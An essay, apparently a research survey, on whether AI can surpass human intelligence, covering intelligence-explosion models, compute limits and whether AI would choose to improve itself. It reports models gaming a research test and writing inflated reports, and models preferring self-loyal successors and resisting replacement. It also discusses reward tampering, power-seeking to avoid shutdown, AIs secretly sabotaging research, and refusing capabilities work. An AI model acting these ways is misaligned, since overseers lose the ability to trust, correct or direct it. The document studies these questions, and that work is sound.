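Sebastian Benthall objected in the same year that an agent can't learn much about the world by rewriting its own code. He modelled an agent that starts with some expectations and revises them by the rules of probability as it makes observations. Better code can make the agent calculate faster, but doesn't give it new observations. This is right, and the data-processing inequality implies much the same, but the agent can make new observations. In AI research these usually come from experiments on a computer, so Benthall's limit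 depends on how many experiments AI can run.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most detailed case in "Against the singularity hypothesis". He argues that an intelligence explosion would require intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. He expects single bottlenecks to hold up the whole process and good ideas to become harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

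The chess example depends partly on the rating scale. In the usual system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. There is no agreed scale for intelligence that would settle which description is right. Thorstad argues against a fast and sustained explosion, but slower growth could also produce superintelligence.

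### A model of the feedback loop

Whether ideas become harder to find faster than AI adds researchers is partly a matter of numbers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β.

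Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

With β set to 1, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these times:

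| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 years | 273 years |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |

At *r* = 1.4 the doublings become so short that quality reaches infinity after about 4.13 years. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues point out that the equation must break down before then because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

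At *r* = 0.7, there is no explosion, but quality still passes any given level if the research continues long enough. So if *r* is below 1, self-improvement would be slow, but AI could still surpass human intelligence.

In this model, Thorstad's chip example has an *r* of roughly 5, because chip density doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014 while research effort doubled about four times. Ideas became much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of density. Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as labour, so *r* for labour alone would be lower.

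### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI, using the number of people who had published in each field as a measure of research labour. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these estimates and start from a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. On these assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

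These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third field, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. An earlier estimate for computer chess has a central value of 0.83.

The estimates of *r* may also be biased. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. The equation has worked fairly well where growth was a few percent a year, but nobody has tested it at the speeds of an intelligence explosion.

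### Why more copies may not be enough

The model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

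Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Suppose AI can write code but can't choose which experiments to run. Making it a thousand times more efficient would produce far more code, but the pace of research would still be limited by how fast people could choose experiments. If AI instead learned to do every task but became no more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers would never grow. An explosion on a fixed supply of chips requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, so each has its own version of *r*, and the lower one determines whether the explosion happens.

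Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year (both on a logarithmic scale). For capability, Tadepalli starts with the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling automates an estimated 60% of the remaining human-only work. After removing the part of this progress that came from bigger computers, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45.

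Both figures are above 1, but their 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 and from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and come from different periods. Efficiency was the lower of the two figures in 80% of the draws, which is a more useful result. The efficiency figure is also the less certain of the two, because published estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ by a factor of ten.

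If the returns are below 1 in this model, growth slows down, but the level of technology still rises without limit, even though AI never automates all of the research tasks.

### Experiments and computing power

Neither version of the model includes the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If a million AI researchers have a million ideas but only enough chips to test a hundred a week, most of the ideas will go untested for a long time. How serious this is depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments, for example by picking out the most promising ideas or learning more from small tests.

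*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. How strongly companies shift towards the cheaper input shows how well it can replace the other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

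The first specification counts computing power directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second uses the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models. These experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown faster than computing power has become cheaper. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

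So the same data support opposite answers, and the data are weak. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption matters most for the second specification, where it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

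A bottleneck of this kind may also leave room for a great deal of acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which computing power and labour are both essential. With equal weights, research output is

(½K^(−0.2) + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5),

where *K* is computing power and *L* is labour, each starting at 1. As *L* grows without limit, its term disappears and output rises to 2⁵, or 32. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. But at that speed a year's progress takes 12 days. The formula limits the rate of progress and sets no limit on the level that AI reaches.

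Better software can also ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives this as a reason to think that progress could keep accelerating. This reasoning holds if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow along with the largest models, each gain in efficiency goes into making both bigger, and the number of experiments stays the same.

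### Long training runs and the last human tasks

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, there could be only about four rounds a year, however quickly AI researchers worked. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can get around this by continuing to improve the same model after its initial training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability in less time. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Even four rounds a year would make forty in a decade, so the length of training runs only delays progress.

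Tasks that are hard to automate are a more difficult problem. If people must do 10% of the work at their usual speed and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes at most ten times faster. Halving the human share to 5% raises that limit to twenty times. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal to whether there is an intelligence explosion, but much less to whether AI hits a ceiling, since people would keep doing them and AI would keep improving at a pace limited by that work. Data can cause similar delays where feedback from the outside world is slow.

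### How much AI research AI does

By late 2026, AI did much of the detailed work of AI research but little of the planning. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August.

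OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may have come from researchers handing over different tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

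Agents seldom did high-level planning at OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People also came up with most of the new ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers in charge of initial training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

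The clearest sign that AI's help speeds up progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

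METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli objects that the company would also have given its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. If the extra experiments are counted as a separate cause, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up.

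The employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, far more than the 1.9-fold increase in the pace of progress. They may have overestimated, since the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. But a gap would also appear if faster researchers spent more of their time waiting for experiments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the length of task that agents reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied.

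### A test of invention

Completing a task that someone else has defined is easier than inventing a new method. To test invention directly, Epoch AI asked two models in October 2026 to develop a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison it chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

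The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. That improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that made their results look better and more original than they were.

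Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training but still didn't fully match it. So the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

The test covers a single invention and compares AI with a published success, which is a demanding standard because human researchers' failed attempts mostly go unpublished. The result is good evidence that AI couldn't yet do this research alone. But Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, so the result is poor evidence of a ceiling.

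*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search in which language models proposed ideas for training small models, a computer tested each idea, and the best ones shaped the next round. Within ten rounds, the search cut the time for one standard training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 and raised a score on another from 48.0% to 69.4%. But the ideas tended to stop improving early. When the researchers instead trained the model that proposed ideas to earn higher scores, its average idea improved but its best idea did not, because it settled on simple ones. A better model might have kept finding improvements for longer, but the study doesn't show whether each generation of models would.

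### What could stop progress for good

Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits. Some of these limits can't be overcome. For example, any method that sorts a list of *n* names by comparing them in pairs needs roughly *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case, so once a program comes close to that number, researchers can't reduce it much further. If every part of an AI system were this close to the best possible design, software research could barely improve it, and further progress would have to come from more or better hardware.

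Nobody knows how capable an AI on today's chips would be at that point. Current software is probably far from it, at least in how it learns, since a child masters language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. The limit would apply equally to programs written by people and by AI. It would keep AI below the human level only if the best possible program on any hardware that anyone could build were less capable than a brain, and nothing in the evidence on diminishing returns suggests that.

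## Whether a capable AI would choose not to improve itself

An AI that could improve itself might choose not to. The usual view is that it would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives this as the reason such AIs probably will. The two arguments against this view are that a capable AI would see its own improvement as a danger and that it would find an easier way to get its reward.

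Here, an AI "wants" clean rooms if it reliably picks the actions that lead to clean rooms. Words such as "want" and "fear" need not imply feelings.

### Salib's argument

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib starts from a familiar worry about people building AI. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a highly capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Salib argues that an AI building a better AI would face the same problem:

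1. High ability is compatible with any goal, so a more capable AI will not automatically share its maker's goals.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to gather resources and resist interference, which makes it dangerous to anyone with different goals.
3. Alignment is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An AI will probably be able to see this danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can solve alignment.
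5. So it will put off improving itself until it has solved alignment.
6. AIs that want to hold back could cooperate to resist the pressure of competition.
7. So self-improvement is fairly unlikely, even once it becomes possible.

Salib defends premise 3 against the objection that an AI could just copy its goal into its successor. Salib's example is an AI whose training rewarded it for making paper clips. If the successor's reward counts only the clips the successor makes, the two will compete for steel. They could share a single reward, but an AI doesn't necessarily learn to value what its training rewards. The original might have come to value bending metal, while the successor might come to value casting after discovering that it is more efficient. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would still regard it as a failure.

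Something similar happened in an experiment that rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world, where each chest required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key increased the AI's reward. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

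Premise 4 matters because the order in which the three abilities appear determines what the AI does:

| Order of appearance | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| It sees the risk before it can do either of the other things | Waits until it can both improve itself and solve alignment |
| It can improve itself, then sees the risk, then solves alignment | Improves for a while, then waits |
| It can improve itself, then solves alignment, then sees the risk | Improves without a pause |
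| It solves alignment first | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks that seeing the risk is easier than improving AI or aligning it. To see the risk, an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Improving AI also requires expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned. Most people can follow the argument about dangerous AI, few can advance the field, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly the human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

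Even if he is right, the AI in his argument has already reached human level, and it would resume improving itself once it had solved alignment. The limit would therefore only delay its improvement, unless alignment is impossible and nobody else can improve the AI.

### Reasons an AI might improve itself anyway

An AI could see the risk and still accept it. Suppose it expects to achieve 10% of its goal with its present abilities, while a successor would achieve 80% if it shared the goal and nothing if it didn't. Building the successor is then the better choice if the chance that it shares the goal is above one in eight. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has even less to lose. For some goals, the danger is irrelevant. A comment on *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, an online post that makes much the same argument as Salib, gives the example of an AI that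 wants as much intelligence in the universe as possible. Such an AI would build a smarter one even if it expected the smarter one to destroy it.

Some improvements seem to leave an AI's goals unchanged. Readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper suggested faster processors, more memory, and add-on tools such as a calculator or a search engine. An AI could also copy itself and delete the copies after each task, or change itself in small steps and keep backups.

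Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky, but he doubted that they would transform an AI's abilities and thought it hard to know which ones are safe. He argued that copies of an AI might compete if each wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends. Even a large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities, just as an emulated person who thought thousands of times faster than everyone else might soon live very differently. Backups would fail if the changed AI no longer wanted to restore its earlier version. This last reply assumes that the changed AI decides, but an unchanged copy could test the new version and decide whether to keep it. A more capable version might deceive the copy, however. The reply about speed is also weaker for modest increases, and a series of these might help the AI judge whether the next step is safe.

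An AI might also find its alignment problem easier than people find theirs. A comment on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that an AI researcher, unlike a human engineer, would have itself as a working program, and perhaps also the process that produced it. That process has already produced one mind with the right goals, so small variations on it might produce others. Salib replies that further training could still change the goals unpredictably. In an interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he accepted that an AI slightly smarter than people might solve alignment faster than they would, which would shorten the pause.

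The most serious objection to a ceiling of this kind is that people can order AI systems to make the improvements. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) describes how AI companies already direct their models to help build the next ones. Salib concedes that people could push AI beyond the human level without any AI choosing to improve itself. Manheim, who wrote the post on refusing capabilities research, hopes that AI systems will decline such work but admits that companies could punish refusals or keep trying until a system complies.

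Salib suggests that AIs might secretly sabotage the research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. But an AI that could thwart every research group in the world indefinitely would hardly be below human level.

Competition makes restraint even harder, because if 99 systems hold back and one doesn't, that one may overtake the rest. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people, because they might show each other their code, and exact copies might predict each other's choices. The first AI able to improve itself would have no rivals to coordinate with. He accepts that cooperation could break down as people build more such systems.

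Manheim's readers also described tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how AI might develop. In one, the AIs declined to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the result. In another, or possibly the same one, an American AI stopped contributing until people it trusted were in charge. People play the AIs in these games, so the refusals mainly show that people find Salib's reasoning natural.

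### How models treat their successors

The best recent evidence comes from Hao and Ho (2026), *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They trained five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" means when a model uses it. One version of each model learned that "I" meant its weights, and other versions learned that it meant the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions.

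Hao and Ho then asked each version to imagine that it had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire. In 96% of cases, the models without the extra training chose a successor that would follow the operator. In the other 4%, they chose one that would be their own continuation. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation 43% to 48% of the time. Versions that identified with their weights or the running process did so 10% or 11% of the time.

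These answers don't test Salib's prediction directly, because no option let the model decline to build a successor. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question that also lacks that option, in which the model chooses between making its successor loyal to the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own.

In a closer test, Hao and Ho proposed replacing the model's weights with different ones that would do the job equally well, and deleting every copy of the old ones. Versions that identified with their weights rejected this 45 percentage points more often than the models did before training. By contrast, versions that identified with their goal agreed to a shutdown 95% of the time if an identical system would take over, and 52% if the replacement was unrelated.

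So a model's reluctance to be replaced may depend on what it takes itself to be, which developers can influence with as few as 1,200 short dialogues. This is evidence against the idea that all capable AIs would share that reluctance. But the models only answered hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version just once. Their results don't show what a more capable system would do if it controlled a real training run.

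### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed a different reason for inaction in a tongue-in-cheek tweet, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, is that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. Bach was mocking the idea of an AI that turns the whole universe into paper clips, since it could much more easily change itself to stop caring about them. In a 1971 novel, Stanisław Lem had made a similar joke about computers that play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

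Wireheading is tampering with one's own reward signal instead of doing the task it was meant to reward. The term goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward area of their brains. According to Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the rats kept pressing the lever, ignored food and water, and died early.

Wireheading differs from other ways of gaming a score because the model tampers with the measurement itself. In Epoch AI's test of invention, some models gamed the score without wireheading by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. A wireheading model would have changed the recorded result.

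Yampolskiy describes an early case in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries and revise its own rules. Some nights it changed its rules to value "making no errors at all" as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Lenat fixed this by moving the code that measured success to where Eurisko couldn't change it. Yampolskiy doubts that such a barrier would stop a superintelligence, but this doubt is about controlling a superintelligence and isn't evidence that building one is impossible.

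Bach's claim also assumes an AI that is already superintelligent. To use it to show that AI can't surpass human intelligence, one would have to argue that every AI starts wireheading before it surpasses people and then stops improving. That argument has two problems.

### Wanting reward and wanting results

One problem is that an AI trained with rewards may not want reward. The AI in the chest experiment received its reward for opening chests but learned to collect keys. Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn to want clean rooms. It would then have no reason to change its score to a million, because it could predict that the rooms would stay dirty. Another robot might learn to want the score itself and would make the change if it could.

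Bach's claim therefore applies only to some AIs. Salib adds that developers tend to discard systems that visibly hack their rewards early in training, which gives other systems an advantage. This selection may also favour systems that hide their reward hacking, so it doesn't guarantee that capable AIs will have the right goals.

The other problem is that a wireheading AI may still have reason to seek power. Suppose it gives itself the maximum reward every day but has a 1% chance each day that someone will switch it off. It can expect about 100 days of reward, and reducing the daily risk to 0.01% would raise that to about 10,000. If it cares about future reward, it has a reason to get better at protecting itself. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* makes this point about an AI that takes over the world to secure maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. An AI that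 cared only about its next reward might do nothing, but then its developers would switch it off and try another design.

### Evidence on reward tampering

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove that tampering is the best policy for an agent that maximises its reward, if tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. Such an agent loses at least 1 − *r* on average each time it works honestly. The proof assumes that tampering is always possible and that the agent is after the reward, which are the points in dispute.

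They also trained two small models on arithmetic, summarising news articles and judging whether film reviews were positive. In one version, each model's reward was the grade it gave its own answers. One model's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while an outside measure put their quality at about 0.05. When the outside measure was the reward, the same model reached about 0.20. The other model inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got about 75% of the answers right, so wireheading doesn't always stop a system from doing its task.

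This experiment is very weak evidence about what a capable AI would choose. To tamper, the models only had to write down a high number, and training made high grades more common because they earned more reward. The models didn't have to understand what they were doing or prefer it to the task. Developers can also remove this opportunity to tamper by having something else do the grading.

Motivation would put a ceiling on AI only if every design engineers could build either refused improvement or became absorbed in stimulating its own reward signal (wireheading), and retraining could not fix this. People show that a mind needn't do either. Some spend their careers trying to build better AI, even though they can take drugs that act directly on the brain's reward system and can understand the danger of building something more capable than themselves.

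## Whether a mind can be better than human or only faster

Even if no machine could ever have an idea that was beyond every human being, machines might still outdo people by having human ideas much faster or in a million places at once. A limit on the quality of a mind's thinking is therefore different from a limit on what machines can achieve.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could far exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the book, summarises them.

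A speed superintelligence, such as a whole-brain emulation on fast hardware, does what a person does, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, according to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024).

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. It is especially good at work that can be split into parts.

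EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as a mind at least as fast as a human's and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Such a mind could do things that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that chimpanzees can't.

Even if machines could never think better than humans, engineers could still speed up an emulation of a good physicist or run a million copies of it. Either system might count as superintelligent under the usual definition, since cognitive performance includes how much a mind gets done and how soon. A sceptic could reserve the word for minds that think better than humans, but would then be making a much weaker claim about what machines will do.

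### The universality argument

David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems supports the case for AI, also gives the best-known argument that no mind can be qualitatively superior to ours. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
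3. The human brain is such a computer.
4. So people can think anything an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can give people the same speed and memory as an AGI.
6. So an AGI would have no lasting superiority over people.

Step 2 comes from Turing, who showed that one machine can imitate any other by following a description of it. A person can follow such a description too. If a chess program examines a million positions before it moves, and Anna needs a minute for each, she can find the same move with pencil and paper in about two years of continuous work.

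These steps concern the brain's hardware, but there is also a question about software, which Deutsch discusses in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if grasping a concept required a special piece of brain, an artificial device could compute the same signals and engineers could connect it to a person. In a passage from one of his books, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he adds that believing in things only superhumans could explain amounts to believing in the supernatural.

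Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, argues differently for a similar conclusion, that machines may be faster and have more capacity than people but "will differ quantitatively and not qualitatively". The argument relies on "universality", a level of learning ability at which a mind can improve itself without limit. Hall concedes that no single animal or person clearly has this ability, since people's understanding of the world tends to settle once they grow up. But science as a whole seems to have no upper bound. For example, scientists can't picture a four-dimensional object, but they can represent one and predict its properties. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines that works as science does.

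### What universality leaves out

The charge of supernaturalism is unfair to Rees. A dog can't understand why its owner keeps it in quarantine, but there is nothing supernatural about quarantine. If a superior mind could explain something that people couldn't follow, the world would still be explicable, though not to us. Deutsch would answer that dogs can't explain anything, whereas people have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand anything that can be explained. So the dispute is about whether there is only one such threshold.

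Deutsch's own view of apes makes his position harder to defend. He guesses that an ape's brain, despite having less memory, could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. If so, a chimpanzee differs from a quantum physicist mainly in software, and universal hardware doesn't guarantee that a mind can understand quantum theory. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no possible program is qualitatively better than the human one. Deutsch doesn't prove this, and says he tentatively assumes that the abilities of a "universal explainer" come together in a single jump.

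Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. After two years Anna has an excellent chess move but doesn't know why it is excellent. One reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing what any of it was for. If Anna worked through a superior mind's program by hand, she would be like the man in Searle's Chinese room, and any superior understanding would belong to the mind she was simulating. This doesn't refute Deutsch, who doesn't equate computing with explaining, but it does mean that step 4 needs more support than steps 1 to 3 provide.

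Human memory and time are severely limited. Working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at once, according to a passage by Bostrom reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather about a billion. At 10 bits a second, the waking hours of an 80-year life come to roughly two gigabytes, so nobody could work through an explanation longer than that.

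Deutsch would class these as limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove, according to step 5. Perhaps it will, but a person with a thousand times as much working memory would no longer be the kind of human that AI has to surpass. A similar upgrade might also let a chimpanzee understand quantum theory.

There may also be ideas that people could understand but would never reach. A program that prints every possible text in order, starting with the shortest, would eventually print every proof and every scientific theory. But there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of just 100 characters, even using only 26 letters and a space, so it wouldn't get to anything interesting in any realistic amount of time. A good mathematician differs from this program in what she finds within a lifetime. One mind could be better than another in the same way, even if both could eventually reach every idea.

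People already seem to differ in ability and not only in speed. Hall remarks that Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people couldn't have seen in any amount of time. Deutsch thinks nearly all such differences come from culture and learning. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that an unknown factor, such as some subtle feature of how adults treat children who look alike, could also produce this correlation. That is possible, but he had no evidence for such a factor.

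Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand any idea, AI could still outperform them at everything over any period that matters to people.

### Intelligence as many abilities

Deutsch and Hall assume that human intelligence is general. The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) denies this and argues that intelligence has so many dimensions that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. His earlier essay *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) describes human intelligence as a "society of intelligences" that occupies a small part of the range of possible kinds.

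Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models alone will lead to human-level AI, also thinks the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. The paper argues that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and they can't see their own blind spots.

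Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said brains are "approximate Turing Machines", which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

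Goldfeder and colleagues answer that under real limits of time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn in theory and LeCun is describing what it can learn in practice.

Neither view implies a ceiling. If Anna is better at mathematics and Ben is better at languages, it may be meaningless to ask which is smarter. But if Clara is better than both at both subjects, she is ahead however the subjects are weighted. In the same way, an AI that was better than people at every task would surpass them even if there were no single scale of intelligence. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He and his colleagues propose as a goal a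 "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that would learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do.

Kelly is more doubtful about superhuman AI, and adds that the dimensions of intelligence are finite and that cost will constrain attempts to copy human thinking in other materials. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, finds his case unconvincing. A finite dimension has a limit, but Kelly would need a further argument to show that people are already near it.

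A view like Kelly's or LeCun's does imply that there may be no single day on which AI overtakes people. It may be far ahead in some abilities while still behind in others.

### How much faster a machine could think

Even if no machine could think better than the best humans, electronic components are much faster than biological ones. AI Impacts' extract from Bostrom gives these figures:

| | Brain | Electronics |
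|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one component | about 200 cycles a second | about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |

Because neurons are slow, anything the brain does in under a second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing many things in parallel. Slow signals also limit its size. If a signal must travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth of a second, those parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart in a brain, but 1,500 kilometres apart in a machine that uses light.

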